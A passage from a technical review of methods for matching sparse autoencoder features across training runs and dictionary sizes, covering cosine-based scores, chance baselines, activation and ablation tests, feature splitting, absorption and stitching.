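where aᵢ and bⱼ are decoder directions. The score depends on the direction of comparison, so Jedryszek and Crook average the two directions. In the example, it is (0.92 + 0.90 + 0.20)/3 = 0.673 from A to B and (0.92 + 0.88 + 0.20)/3 = 0.667 from B to A.

Song and colleagues use a one-to-one matching instead and call their score the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC:

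PW-MCC(A, B) = (1/F) max_π Σᵢ |cos(aᵢ, b_π(i))|.

PW-MCC averages cosines between weights and, despite its name, does not correlate activations. In the example it is 1.98/3 = 0.66. If both scores treat signs the same way, PW-MCC cannot exceed the mean maximum cosine, because no feature's assigned partner is more similar to it than its nearest neighbour. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, the gap between the two scores was small, and both changed in the same way with width, k and training length.

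Deciding which features are safe to pool requires the list of pairs that pass the threshold, which neither score provides. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosine similarities of matched features form two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated pairs, so the average similarity may describe hardly any individual feature.

### Requiring the encoders to agree

Decoder directions are only half of each feature, which is why Paulo and Belrose's criterion, described earlier, covers the encoder rows too. In symbols, features i and j are shared only if

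π_dec(i) = π_enc(i) = j, with decoder cosine and encoder cosine both at least 0.7.

The encoder row adds information because it has to detect one direction despite interference from other features. Two runs can therefore learn the same decoder direction but different encoder rows if the rest of their dictionaries differ. This matters for attribution graphs because each entry of W = EJD combines an upstream feature's decoder direction with a downstream feature's encoder row. A feature in the middle of a circuit is both upstream and downstream of others, so its decoder direction and encoder row both need to match across runs.

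The double criterion can exclude many pairs. In Jedryszek and Crook's digit experiment with standard training choices and no weight penalty, 48% of features had a counterpart with a decoder cosine above 0.7, but only 1.7% met the double criterion.

Disagreement between the encoder and decoder matchings is a useful warning. Paulo and Belrose found an average cosine of 0.72 where the two matchings chose the same partner and 0.33 where they did not. But agreement alone is weak evidence of a match. For the SAE that Ghosh and colleagues trained on 5 million tokens, the two matchings chose the same partner in the reference run for 66.6% of features, although only about 2% met the full criterion. The average decoder cosine was 0.454.

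Some of that agreement may come from the starting weights. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs from a similar comparison, and in two of them the feature has the same index in both runs (2782 and 1507). By the index check described earlier, the runs probably started from the same weights. The two matchings agreed on the pair with index 2782 even though its features no longer had much in common. The average of their encoder and decoder cosines was below 0.2, and one feature responded to the word "average" and nearby statistical expressions, while the other responded to mathematical formatting and code.

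### Setting the threshold

A threshold should at least exclude matches that would arise by chance. In d dimensions, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. A feature's nearest neighbour is the best of F candidates, and for random directions the best of F cosines is about

√(2 ln F / d).

For F = 16,384 and d = 768, the size of GPT-2's activation vectors, this gives 0.16. With the same F and d = 32, it gives 0.78. The formula gives somewhat high values, especially when d is small. A more exact calculation gives averages of 0.14 and 0.64. In 768 dimensions, a cosine of 0.7 is therefore far higher than chance would produce. In 32 dimensions, about one feature in twenty would have a partner above 0.7 in a random dictionary, and in 16 dimensions a typical feature would have about 14 such partners.

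Two features can match better than chance and still be different features. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both features in each of 20 matched pairs per cosine range and rate the similarity of the two descriptions from 1 to 10. They used TopK runs on Pythia-160M, where d is also 768.

| Cosine of the pair | Number of pairs | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.065–0.113 | 34 | 1.7 |
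| 0.113–0.195 | 311 | 2.2 |
| 0.195–0.336 | 975 | 3.3 |
| 0.336–0.580 | 1,423 | 4.1 |
| 0.580–1.000 | 13,640 | 8.3 |

Between two random dictionaries of this size, the largest of the 268 million cosines would be about 0.21. A cosine of 0.4 is therefore not due to chance, but most pairs of features in that range still have descriptions that don't match. These features may overlap or belong to the same general area without responding to the same concept.

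The jump in the last row supports a threshold above 0.58, but the range is too wide to single out 0.7. The examples in Paulo and Belrose's paper don't establish 0.7 as the threshold either, because the way they were selected exaggerates the contrast. Paulo and Belrose chose pairs above 0.7 that had two good descriptions, and pairs below 0.7 that had one good description and one poor one. For example, a pair at 0.75 has two descriptions of percent signs, while a pair at 0.44 combines legal abbreviations with punctuation.

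The 0.7 threshold is a convention. Gerasimov and colleagues varied it for several types of SAE. As the threshold rose, the share of features that recur in nearly every run fell, but the ranking of the types stayed the same. Comparisons between types are therefore fairly safe, but researchers should also check a pooled result at a lower and a higher threshold, such as 0.6 and 0.8.

### Chance levels for real activations

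The calculation for random directions assumes that all directions are equally likely. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the features of a dictionary trained on them tend to point along those high-variance directions. Two unrelated features can therefore have a fairly high cosine similarity just because both do so.

If one direction in a 768-dimensional space carries 10% of the variance and the other 767 share the rest equally, random vectors with this covariance have a typical cosine of roughly 0.1, about what one would expect in 100 dimensions. If all directions had equal variance, the typical cosine would be 0.036. Estimating chance agreement from the number of entries in the activation vector can therefore make it look less likely than it is.

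A better baseline, or null, is a pair of random dictionaries. The researcher draws their vectors from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, scales them to length one and runs the same matching code on them. This baseline fails for a model like GPT-2, where a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance. Almost every random vector would lie along that direction, and no real match could beat the baseline. In that case, it is more sensible to use the covariance of the learned decoder directions.

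Common baselines don't fully control for the effect of the activations' covariance. The random rotation that Lim and colleagues used, for example, turns a dictionary away from the directions that the activations favour. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of thresholds, few of the SAEs' features recurred across runs, so the training procedure alone doesn't produce the agreement seen on the real model. But an untrained network's activations have a different covariance, so this control doesn't isolate the effect of covariance.

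The baseline must also use the same score as the result. Patil and colleagues matched dictionaries of 512 features in 128 dimensions and found an average cosine of 0.265 to 0.270 between runs. The same one-to-one matching gave 0.255 for random dictionaries. Random dictionaries of this size have a higher average nearest-neighbour cosine, roughly 0.265, so using that number as the baseline would have erased even this small difference.

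Their result also shows how weight matching can miss real agreement. The activations they studied had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions the activity occupies, of only 2.7 to 5.5, so many different sets of decoder directions can produce the same coefficients. Each feature's activations correlated at 0.81 to 0.86 with those of its best counterpart in another run, even though the decoder directions were barely more similar than chance. High correlations are also easier to get by chance with so few effective dimensions, so these figures need their own baseline.

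Liu derived the mean maximum cosine expected by chance for random directions, and the result was within 0.03% of simulated values in 128 to 1,024 dimensions. In a small transformer for arithmetic modulo 113, the reconstruction error levelled off by epoch 20, while the cosine between TopK runs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs and approached 0.73, or 2.44 times chance. Runs on Pythia-410M reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance, but their cosine was probably around 0.5, because the chance level in 1,024 dimensions is about 0.11 for a few thousand features. Reports should give the cosine alongside the ratio, since a larger ratio doesn't necessarily mean closer agreement.

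*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, presented at ICML 2026, compares each stability score with its own random-dictionary baseline. In short training runs on stored activations, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of chance. Longer training raised decoder similarity, but agreement in the features' activations and effects lagged behind.

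## Testing whether matched features do the same thing

Two features can have the same decoder direction and still be active on different inputs. The decoder direction determines what a feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active, but the encoder row, the bias and the selection rule determine whether it is active.

Suppose both runs have learned the decoder direction d for month names, and a perpendicular direction e encodes legal text. Run A's feature has the encoder row d, run B's has d − e, and both have a bias of −0.5. On the activation 2d, both features score 1.5. On 2d + 2e, a month name in a legal document, run A's feature still scores 1.5, but run B's scores −0.5 and does not activate. Run B could learn this encoder row if another of its features activates on month names in legal text. The decoder cosine is 1 and the encoder cosine is 0.71, so the pair passes even Paulo and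 Belrose's double criterion.

Under TopK, two features can behave differently even if all their weights are identical, because they compete with different features. If both score 2.9, and the cutoff is 2.8 in run A and 3.0 in run B, only the feature in run A activates.

*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) reports two silent matches in a small artificial model that represented 22 known concepts. A TopK SAE recovered all 22 with an absolute decoder cosine of at least 0.90. For two of them, the matched feature was never active on 500 inputs containing the concept, although the cosines were 0.9997 and 0.9998. The model had stored some concepts in pairs, pointing in opposite directions along one line, and the SAE had learned a single feature for each line, which responds only to the concept on its positive side. Because absolute cosines ignore sign, that feature also matched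 the concept on the negative side. Keeping the sign would have rejected both silent matches.

Bal also trained an SAE with k = 13 instead of 4, which recovered fewer of the concepts. The correlation between a match's cosine and how specifically removing the matched feature affected the right concept (on a log scale) was 0.86 for k = 4 and 0.47 for k = 13. Each correlation is based on about 20 features, but they suggest that the cosine is less reliable in SAEs that recover fewer concepts, which most need checking.

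### Matching by activation

The direct way to find such differences is to run both SAEs on the same text and correlate their coefficients. If zᵢ(t) is the coefficient of feature i in run A on token t, and z′ⱼ(t) that of feature j in run B, their correlation over T tokens is

corr(i, j) = Σₜ (zᵢ(t) − mean zᵢ)(z′ⱼ(t) − mean z′ⱼ) / (T sᵢ s′ⱼ),

where sᵢ and s′ⱼ are the standard deviations. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models*, used activation correlations to pair features from different language models, whose decoder directions lie in different spaces. For two runs on one model, a table of correlations can simply take the place of the table of cosines in the one-to-one matching.

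Choi and colleagues used activations to check weight matching. For SAEs on CLIP, a model of images and text, they computed a second one-to-one matching from how strongly each feature responded to each of 50,000 ImageNet images. They calculated their consistency scores under both matchings, which shows whether a conclusion depends on how the features were paired.

With k = 64, each token adds 64 × 64 products to the table, so 10 million tokens take about 41 billion multiplications, far fewer than training an SAE. At a width of 32,768, the table has 1.07 billion entries. Rare features are the main difficulty, because one active once per million tokens has only about ten active tokens in that sample, too few for a reliable correlation. The text used to choose a partner also shouldn't be used to report how well the pair agrees, because the highest of 32,768 correlations is partly due to chance.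 Choosing partners on one part of the text and measuring agreement on the other avoids this.

Correlation is also incomplete because it doesn't measure what the features add to the activation. A feature for month names and a feature for dates might both be active on "March" and correlate well in a collection of news articles. But if their decoder directions differ, removing one has a different effect from removing the other.

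### Matching by optimal transport

Cao, Do and Thai (2026), in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, compare the kinds of activation vectors that features respond to. They designed the method for matching features across layers, where decoder directions are harder to compare, but it can also be applied to two runs at one layer. It has four steps:

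1. For each feature, collect the 500 tokens with the largest coefficients and weight each token by its share of their total.
2. Represent each token by its activation vector at one common layer. Two runs at the same layer already share these vectors.
3. Average the vectors into a weighted centre for each feature, and shortlist the 25 candidates with the nearest centres.
4. Compute the transport distance to each shortlisted candidate and choose the smallest.

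The transport distance is the lowest cost of turning one weighted set of vectors into the other:

distance(i, j) = min Σ π_pq C_pq.

Here C_pq is the distance between vector p of one feature and vector q of the other, and π_pq is the weight moved from p to q. The total weight moved out of each p must equal p's weight from step 1, and the total moved into each q must equal q's. Suppose one feature responds equally to contexts at positions 0 and 10 on a line, and another responds only to a context at position 5. Their centres are the same, but the transport distance is 5 because all the weight has to move 5 units.

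Multiplying a feature's coefficients by a constant doesn't change its top tokens or their shares, so the distance doesn't depend on scale. At a width of 16,384, shortlisting 25 candidates per feature reduces the number of transport problems from 268 million to about 410,000.

Cao and colleagues had a language model describe the features in 100 matched pairs and judge whether the descriptions were similar. Between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma-2 2B, it judged the descriptions similar for 58.6% of the transport matches and 20.4% of the matches by decoder cosine. Between layers 5 and 6 of GPT-2, the rates were close, at 68.2% and 66.2%. The full transport calculation may not be necessary. Comparing only the weighted centres gave a higher rate than full transport between layers 12 and 25 of Gemma (39.6% against 33.6%), and using 16 tokens per feature worked about as well as using 500 between layers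 12 and 13.

However, similar descriptions are not evidence of similar effects. Cao and colleagues also replaced features with their matches in the reconstruction and measured the language model's prediction loss. For matches between layers 12 and 13 of Gemma, the loss was 2.74784 with transport and 2.74774 with decoder cosine. Either the better descriptions made no functional difference, or this measure is too insensitive to detect one.

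Transport can also match features that are never active together. If one feature responds to January through June and another to July through December, they respond to similar vectors, so the distance between them may be small even though their correlation would be slightly negative. Matching such features is useful across layers, but across seeds it can treat two halves of a concept as the same feature. Transport is therefore best used to propose candidate matches, which can then be checked by correlation.

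### The output test

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li removes a feature at one layer, separately removes its match from another run, and compares the two changes in the model's output. The models are DINOv2 and SigLIP, vision encoders that cut an image into patches and compute a vector, also called a token, for each patch at every layer.

Let h be the activations at the edited layer, g the rest of the model, and aᵢ what feature i contributes to h, which is its coefficient times its decoder direction on every token. The effect of removing the feature is

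δᵢ = g(h − aᵢ) − g(h).

If δ′ is the effect of removing the match, the output error of the pair is

ε = Σ‖δ′ − δᵢ‖² / Σ‖δᵢ‖²,

summed over 500 images that the SAEs did not see in training. The pair passes if ε is at most 0.25, so the difference between the two effects can be at most half the size of the original effect. A match whose removal does nothing has an error of 1. One with an effect in the right direction but of half the size has an error of exactly 0.25. For effects of equal size, the error is 2(1 − cosine), so they need a cosine of at least 0.875 to pass.

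In each of three settings, Li trained five ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty, each from a different seed. Li then sampled 128 features from each SAE and matched them one-to-one with features in each of the other four by decoder cosine similarity, which gave 5 × 128 × 4 = 2,560 pairs per setting. In this table, a strong match has decoder and encoder cosine similarities that are both above 0.7.

| Setting | Width | Features active per token | Strong matches | Pairs that pass | Share of all pairs | Share of strong matches |
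|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 552 | 512 | 304 | 12% | 59% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 223 | 1,338 | 1,057 | 41% | 79% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 76 | 2,016 | 1,790 | 70% | 89% |

No weak match passed in any setting, so the 0.7 criterion is useful for rejecting pairs. It is much less reliable for accepting them. At DINOv2 layer 6, 208 of the 512 strong matches failed, and a researcher who relied on the weights alone would have treated each of those pairs as the same feature.

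The pass rate depends heavily on the setting. Li designed the test on a fourth setting, DINOv2 layer 11 with 6,144 features, where 41% of pairs passed. The rate was 12% at layer 6 with the same width, and 70% at layer 11 with half the width. The layer 6 SAEs are an unfavourable case because they are barely sparse, using 552 features to describe a vector with 768 entries. Edits there also pass through six later layers instead of one. The experiment can't separate the effect of low sparsity from that of the extra layers.

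The choice of bound matters less. With a stricter bound of 0.1 the three rates are 7.5%, 34% and 61%, and with a looser bound of 0.5 they are 16%, 46% and 75%.

### Controls for the output test

Li compared these rates with several kinds of pairs that should fail:

- In the random-decoder control, the second SAE keeps its decoder directions at their random starting values and learns only its encoder and biases. None of the 3,200 pairs passed in any setting.
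- In the surrogate control, the second SAE trains on random vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. One of 2,560 pairs passed at DINOv2 layer 11 and none at SigLIP layer 11. Li did not run this control at layer 6.
- In the permuted control, both SAEs are the real ones, but each feature gets the match of another sampled feature. None of 1,536 pairs passed in any setting. With their proper matches, 54, 230 and 356 of 512 pairs of the same features passed.

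The permuted control is the most relevant for pooling because it keeps the same trained SAEs and changes only the pairing. Li added it after seeing the main results, but because there were no passes, Li had little room to choose an analysis that favoured the result.

Li also ran the test on altered copies of the SAEs. Every pair passed on the reordered and rescaled copies described earlier. In another copy, Li left the decoder directions in place and shuffled the encoder rows and biases among the features. Every pair then had a decoder cosine of exactly 1, but none of the 640 pairs in each setting passed. Decoder directions alone are therefore not reliable evidence of a feature's effect, although they are a useful guide in normally trained SAEs because the encoder and decoder are learned together.

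A weak match might fail because the other run split the feature's job among several features. To test this, Li built replacements from up to eight features, added one at a time, and from a weighted sum of all the features in the other SAE. Even the weighted sum passed for only 2 of 2,048 weak matches at DINOv2 layer 6, 4 of 1,222 at SigLIP layer 11 and 11 of 544 at DINOv2 layer 11. Simple splitting therefore explains few of the failures in these settings.

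Features that pass in one other run tend to pass in the rest. At DINOv2 layer 6, 50 of the 640 sampled features passed in all four other runs. If each comparison had an independent 12% chance of passing, we would expect about 0.1. The pass rate is therefore an average over features with different chances of passing.

The test doesn't establish that matched features have the same meaning. Li tried to check this with the images' object labels, but more than nine in ten sampled features didn't correspond to any labelled object.

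### A cheaper screen

The output test has to run the later layers again for every feature it removes. A cheaper option is to compare what the two features add at the edited layer itself. If their coefficients on token t are zₜ and z′ₜ, and their decoder directions d and d′ have length one, the squared difference between their contributions is

Σ‖zₜd − z′ₜd′‖² = Σzₜ² + Σz′ₜ² − 2(d·d′) Σzₜz′ₜ.

Dividing by Σzₜ² gives the layer error:

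layer error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c = d·d′ is the decoder cosine. The code norm ratio r = ‖z′‖/‖z‖ compares how strongly the two features are active overall. The code cosine ρ = Σzₜz′ₜ / (‖z‖‖z′‖) measures whether they are active on the same tokens in the same proportions. For sparse features, ρ is close to the correlation of their coefficients.

Li applies the same bound of 0.25. With r = 1 and c = 0.95, a pair with a code cosine of 0.95 passes because 2 − 2 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.195, while a pair with a code cosine of 0.90 fails at 0.29.

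The formula also shows that a decoder threshold of 0.7 is lenient. For given c and ρ, the error is smallest when r = cρ, where it equals 1 − c²ρ². A pair can therefore pass only if cρ is at least √0.75, or 0.866. At a decoder cosine of 0.7, the error is at least 0.51 even if the two features activate on the same tokens in exactly the same proportions. If r is 1 and ρ is 0.90, the median activation correlation that Lim and colleagues found, the decoder cosine has to be at least 0.97 for the pair to pass.

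Li compared this screen with a rule based only on weights. The rule predicts that a pair will pass the output test when its decoder cosine is at least 0.96 and its encoder cosine is at least 0.71, thresholds that Li fitted on the development setting. The table shows how many of 2,560 pairs each method predicted wrongly.

| Rule and data | DINOv2, layer 6 | SigLIP, layer 11 | DINOv2, layer 11, half width |
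|---|---|---|---|
| Cosines, original images | 57 | 66 | 86 |
| Layer error, original images | 34 | 23 | 34 |
| Cosines, new images | 65 | 56 | 81 |
| Layer error, new images | 42 | 27 | 28 |
| Cosines, new features | 58 | 63 | 63 |
| Layer error, new features | 33 | 32 | 38 |

The layer error makes fewer mistakes throughout. Li introduced it only after seeing the outcomes on the original images, so the results on new images and new features are better evidence. For those, Li fixed the threshold beforehand at 0.246, the best value in the development setting. Some of the remaining errors are probably noise, because the output test gives different results on the two halves of the original images for 28, 41 and 46 pairs.

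Both rules are right for well over 95% of pairs, but two fixed cosine thresholds may not transfer to other models. The layer error needs no threshold tuned to the model, and its bound can be interpreted directly. It is also faster, adding 0.01 seconds per pair at DINOv2 layer 6, compared with 1.08 seconds for the output test.

Wrongly accepting a pair is worse than wrongly rejecting one, because it puts two different effects into one average instead of only losing a usable match. On the new images, 8, 18 and 11 pairs passed the layer screen but failed the output test. Running the output test only on pairs where the two rules disagree would require 37 to 68 tests per setting, but would leave 13 to 27 wrong predictions among the pairs where they agree.

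Noise does not explain all the errors. Li took eight pairs on which the layer error and the output test had consistently disagreed and tested them on 250 more images. The disagreement clearly persisted for one pair, at DINOv2 layer 11, which had a layer error of 0.178 and an output error of 0.451. The two features' effects on the output were nearly the same size, with a ratio of 1.08. The algebra used for the layer error gives a cosine between the effects of about 0.92 at the edited layer and 0.79 at the output. The model's last block had amplified a small difference between the features, and no comparison at the edited layer can detect that amplification.

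### Evidence from language models

There seem to be no published pass rates of this kind for language models, or for TopK SAEs on any model, so Li's percentages shouldn't be applied to either. The algebra behind the layer error holds for any SAE, but how well that error predicts the effect at the output depends on the later layers.

The closest evidence concerns links between layers. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) looked for target features at layer 8 of Pythia-160M that could be predicted from a layer 7 feature together with a feature in the output of layer 8's feedforward sublayer. When they removed the feedforward feature, the target changed by at least two of its standard deviations in 38,125 cases. In 88.0% of these cases, neither the layer 7 feature nor the feedforward feature had a decoder cosine of 0.7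 or more with the target. In a partial check on Gemma-3 4B, the share was 53.6%.

These figures are weaker evidence against decoder cosine than they appear. A high cosine still predicted an effect, since 70.2% of cases were strong when the feedforward feature and the target had a cosine of at least 0.7, compared with 14.5% overall. Two standard deviations can also be a small change for a sparse feature. A feature that is active on one token in a thousand, with a coefficient of 5, has a standard deviation of about 0.16 over all tokens, so a change of 0.32, or 6% of its usual coefficient, would count as strong.

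Low cosines are also expected here, because how much the target's score changes depends on its encoder row, which the decoder cosine does not include. Droste and colleagues therefore give good reason not to infer circuit links from decoder cosines, but they did not test whether features matched across seeds have different effects.

Researchers who pool attributions on a language model can test matches on the metric they plan to use. This is worth doing even for pairs with a low layer error, because a metric depends on only one direction in the activation space. The attribution for removing a feature with coefficient z and decoder direction d is −z(∇m·d), where ∇m is the gradient of the metric with respect to the activation. If both features have a coefficient of 1 and their decoder cosine is 0.95, the layer error is only 0.10. But if the gradient has length one and a cosine of 0.2 with d,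 the feature's attribution is −0.20, while its match's could be anywhere from −0.50 to +0.12.

The extremes occur only if the difference between the two decoder directions aligns with the gradient. A random difference in 768 dimensions would typically shift the attribution by about 0.01. But the difference may not be random with respect to the metric, so it is worth computing both features' attributions on held-out text, which takes little extra work. If the attributions often have opposite signs, the pair should not be averaged for that metric, even if the weights are very similar.

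## Matching dictionaries of different sizes

A one-to-one matching between a dictionary of width 4,096 and one of width 16,384 leaves at least 12,288 features unmatched, however well both runs trained. The Hungarian algorithm still works on the rectangular table, but it can match at most 25% of the larger dictionary, so the percentage of shared features should be calculated from the size of the smaller one.

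One-to-one matching also produces some misleading pairs. In *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, Bussmann and Leask trained SAEs of several widths on GPT-2. The SAE of width 768 had a single feature for weekdays, while the SAE of width 49,152 had separate features for Monday, Tuesday and the other days. A one-to-one matching pairs the weekday feature with only one of these, say Monday. The Monday feature does not activate on a prompt about Tuesday, so averaging the pair would halve the weekday feature's attribution.

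### Feature splitting

The weekday case is an example of feature splitting, in which several narrower features in a larger dictionary replace one feature in a smaller dictionary. Bricken and colleagues, who first described it, found a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text) that became three features in a larger dictionary.

Bussmann and Leask note that the weekday feature's decoder direction is close to the mean of the directions for single days. This makes it possible to work out how splitting appears in the cosine matrix. If n narrow features all have a cosine of c with one another, each has a cosine of

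√((1 + (n − 1)c) / n)

with their mean. For seven features with c = 0.5 this gives 0.76, so all seven pass a threshold of 0.7. With c = 0.3 it gives 0.63, and none of them pass. The broad feature's row therefore contains several similar, moderately high entries instead of one very high one, and a fixed threshold can catch the whole family or miss it entirely.

The narrow features activate on different tokens but together cover the tokens that activate the broad feature. If the seven days are equally common, each day's feature correlates with the weekday feature at only about 0.38, while the sum of the seven features' coefficients correlates with it at close to 1.

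*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) detects splits with a classifier limited to k features. It counts a split when adding a feature raises the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, by more than 0.03. In one Gemma Scope SAE, one feature responded to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another to tokens starting with a capital "L". Going from one feature to two raised F1 by about 0.08, and each further feature added less than 0.01.

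### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, the general feature is still present but isn't active on some inputs where it should be, because a more specific feature represents the general concept there. Chanin and colleagues found a Gemma Scope feature that was active on most tokens starting with "S" but not on "short", where a feature for that word was active instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that encodes the first letter, but the feature was active about five times as strongly as the general feature usually is, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Removing the "short" feature strongly reduced the model's preference for the correct letter, but removing only the part of its direction that doesn't encode the letter had no significant effect.

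Absorption pays off whenever one concept implies another. Let f₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and f₂ a perpendicular direction for "short", and let δ measure the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with these weights:

encoder rows: f₁ − δf₂ and f₂

decoder directions: f₁ and f₂ + δf₁

On another word starting with "S", the activation is f₁ and the coefficients are 1 and 0. On "short", the activation is f₁ + f₂ and the coefficients are 1 − δ and 1. The reconstruction is (1 − δ)f₁ + f₂ + δf₁ = f₁ + f₂, which is exact for every δ. But the coefficients sum to 2 − δ, so the L1 penalty falls as absorption increases.

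The second decoder direction in this derivation is longer than one, so scaling it to length one raises its coefficient to √(1 + δ²). The sum on "short" becomes 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls from 2 without absorption to 1.41 with full absorption. In a small artificial experiment where the strength of the general concept varied, Chanin and colleagues measured coefficients of 0.22 and 1.27, which match 1 − δ and √(1 + δ²) at δ = 0.78. They call this partial absorption because the general feature remains weakly active.

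TopK SAEs have no L1 penalty, but absorption frees one of the k places for another feature. Chanin and colleagues observed absorption in TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B and in every other language model SAE they tested. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with fewer active features per token.

Their measured absorption rate is probably too low. The metric counts a case only if the general features are inactive and one specific feature affects the output much more than any other, so it misses partial absorption and absorption by several features at once. It also relies on removing features at the original token, so it stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

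Weight matching can miss absorption almost completely. Suppose the general concept has strength a on the token and the specific one has strength b. An absorbing feature then has a cosine of a/√(a² + b²) with the general direction. To stay inactive on this token, the general feature needs an encoder row proportional to f₁ − (a/b)f₂, which has a cosine of b/√(a² + b²) with the row it would have without absorption. If both concepts are equally strong, both cosines are 0.71. In the "short" example, however, the absorbing feature's cosine is 0.12, which implies that b is about eight times a and the encoder cosine is 0.99. The general feature's decoder direction doesn't change. The general feature would therefore easily pass Paulo and Belrose's double criterion when matched between a run with this absorption and one without it.

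### An example with "starts with L"

Suppose two runs each have a feature for tokens that start with "L", and the cosine between the two features' decoder vectors is 1. Run A's feature is active on all such tokens, but run B's is inactive on "lion" because B's lion feature has absorbed the first letter. In a sample of 100,000 tokens, 4,000 start with "L", and 200 of those are "lion". For simplicity, let every active coefficient be 1.

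Run A's feature is active on 4,000 tokens and run B's on 3,800, all of which are among A's 4,000. They overlap on 3,800 of 4,000 tokens, or 95%. The correlation of their coefficients is

(0.038 − 0.040 × 0.038) / √(0.040 × 0.960 × 0.038 × 0.962) = 0.97.

The table also shows what happens if run B's other features absorb the letter on more words. The layer error is Li's measure from the previous section, with run A as the reference.

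| "L" tokens on which run B is silent | Overlap | Correlation | Layer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 200 ("lion" only) | 95% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 75% | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| 2,000 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Absorbing "lion" barely lowers the agreement over the whole sample, so the pair passes any reasonable test. But on the 200 "lion" tokens, the agreement drops from 100% to zero. If the prompt under study contains "lion" and run A's feature has an attribution of 0.6, the average over both runs is 0.3, because run B's share is in its lion feature, which the average leaves out.

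Agreement on general text is therefore not enough. It also helps to list the tokens on which one feature is active and its partner is inactive. If these are mostly the same few words, and the same more specific feature is active on them each time, absorption is the likely cause. If they are scattered and the active feature's coefficients are small, the partner may only have missed the TopK cutoff.

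### Stitching two dictionaries

A larger dictionary contains features for concepts that a smaller one lacks, as well as new versions of the smaller one's features. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, distinguish the two kinds by stitching, which means adding features from one SAE to another and measuring how the reconstruction error changes. The error falls if an added feature carries information the second SAE lacks, and rises if it repeats information already there, because the reconstruction then counts that information twice.

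They used ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 and sorted the larger dictionary's features by their highest decoder cosine with any feature in the smaller one. Below 0.7 they call a feature novel, and above 0.7 a reconstruction feature. Bussmann and Leask give the counts for adding each feature of a 1,536-wide dictionary separately to one of width 768:

| Highest cosine with the smaller dictionary | Error falls | Error rises |
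|---|---|---|
| at most 0.7 (novel) | 628 | 29 |
| above 0.7 (reconstruction) | 281 | 598 |

A low cosine is a reliable sign of new information, since 96% of novel features lowered the error. But 32% of reconstruction features also lowered it, so a high cosine is a much weaker sign of redundancy. One novel feature responded to "make sure", and its closest match in the smaller dictionary had a cosine of only 0.35. On tokens where this feature was active, the smaller SAE's error rose by 0.589, about twice the increase in the larger SAE.

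Run-to-run variation can't explain most of these novel features. When Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, 94% of features had a match with cosine similarity above 0.7, versus 57% in this comparison between different widths.

Bussmann and Leask describe the 0.7 threshold as somewhat arbitrary, and it doesn't carry over to other models. On two Gemma Scope SAEs, adding features switched from helpful to harmful at a cosine similarity of about 0.4. Song and colleagues' comparison of descriptions showed that two features with a similarity that low often respond to different concepts.

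To replace features instead of adding them, Leask and colleagues link each small-dictionary feature to every large-dictionary feature whose cosine similarity to it exceeds the threshold. Features linked directly or through other features form a group. They then swap all of a group's small-dictionary features for its large-dictionary features at once. Swaps usually raised the reconstruction error a little but almost always reduced the number of active features.

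These groups are better for reconstruction than for interpretation, because a chain of links can put unrelated features in the same group. For example, two features that each have a cosine similarity of 0.7 with a third can be perpendicular to each other.

### Meta-autoencoders

Some features in the larger dictionary were linked to several features in the smaller one, the reverse of splitting. Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. A small dictionary might have three features for colours and three for shapes, and represent a blue square with one of each. A dictionary with nine features can give every combination its own feature and use only one per input, which is sparser but adds no information.

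To look for such combinations, they trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a large dictionary instead of on the model's activations. This meta-autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system had parts for mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

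A language model given only the descriptions of a feature's parts picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so the parts leave out much of what distinguishes the features.

The parts also resembled features from an ordinary SAE of width 3,072 on the same model. When Leask and colleagues replaced them with their closest counterparts in an SAE of similar width and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse. A smaller dictionary can therefore supply the parts directly. Using it this way helps because matching by pairwise cosine misses most combinations. For example, a direction made of four equal, perpendicular parts has a cosine of only 0.5 with each.

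### Building one-to-many groups

These findings suggest a procedure for matching a feature in a small dictionary with a group of features in a larger one. No published study seems to have tested the whole procedure, so its numerical limits are starting points.

1. Make a one-to-one matching and keep the pairs that also agree on text, including the prompts that the claim is about. Only the remaining features need groups.
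2. For each remaining feature of the small dictionary, collect candidates from the larger one. Include those above the cosine threshold at which stitched features start to raise the error. To catch absorption, add any feature with a positive decoder cosine that is often active where the small feature is active and its best partner is silent.
3. Start with the best single candidate and add others one at a time, always choosing the one that lowers the coverage error (defined below) the most. Stop when the next member would lower it by less than 0.03, or at eight members.
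4. Measure the coverage error again on text that played no part in choosing the members, and on the prompts themselves.

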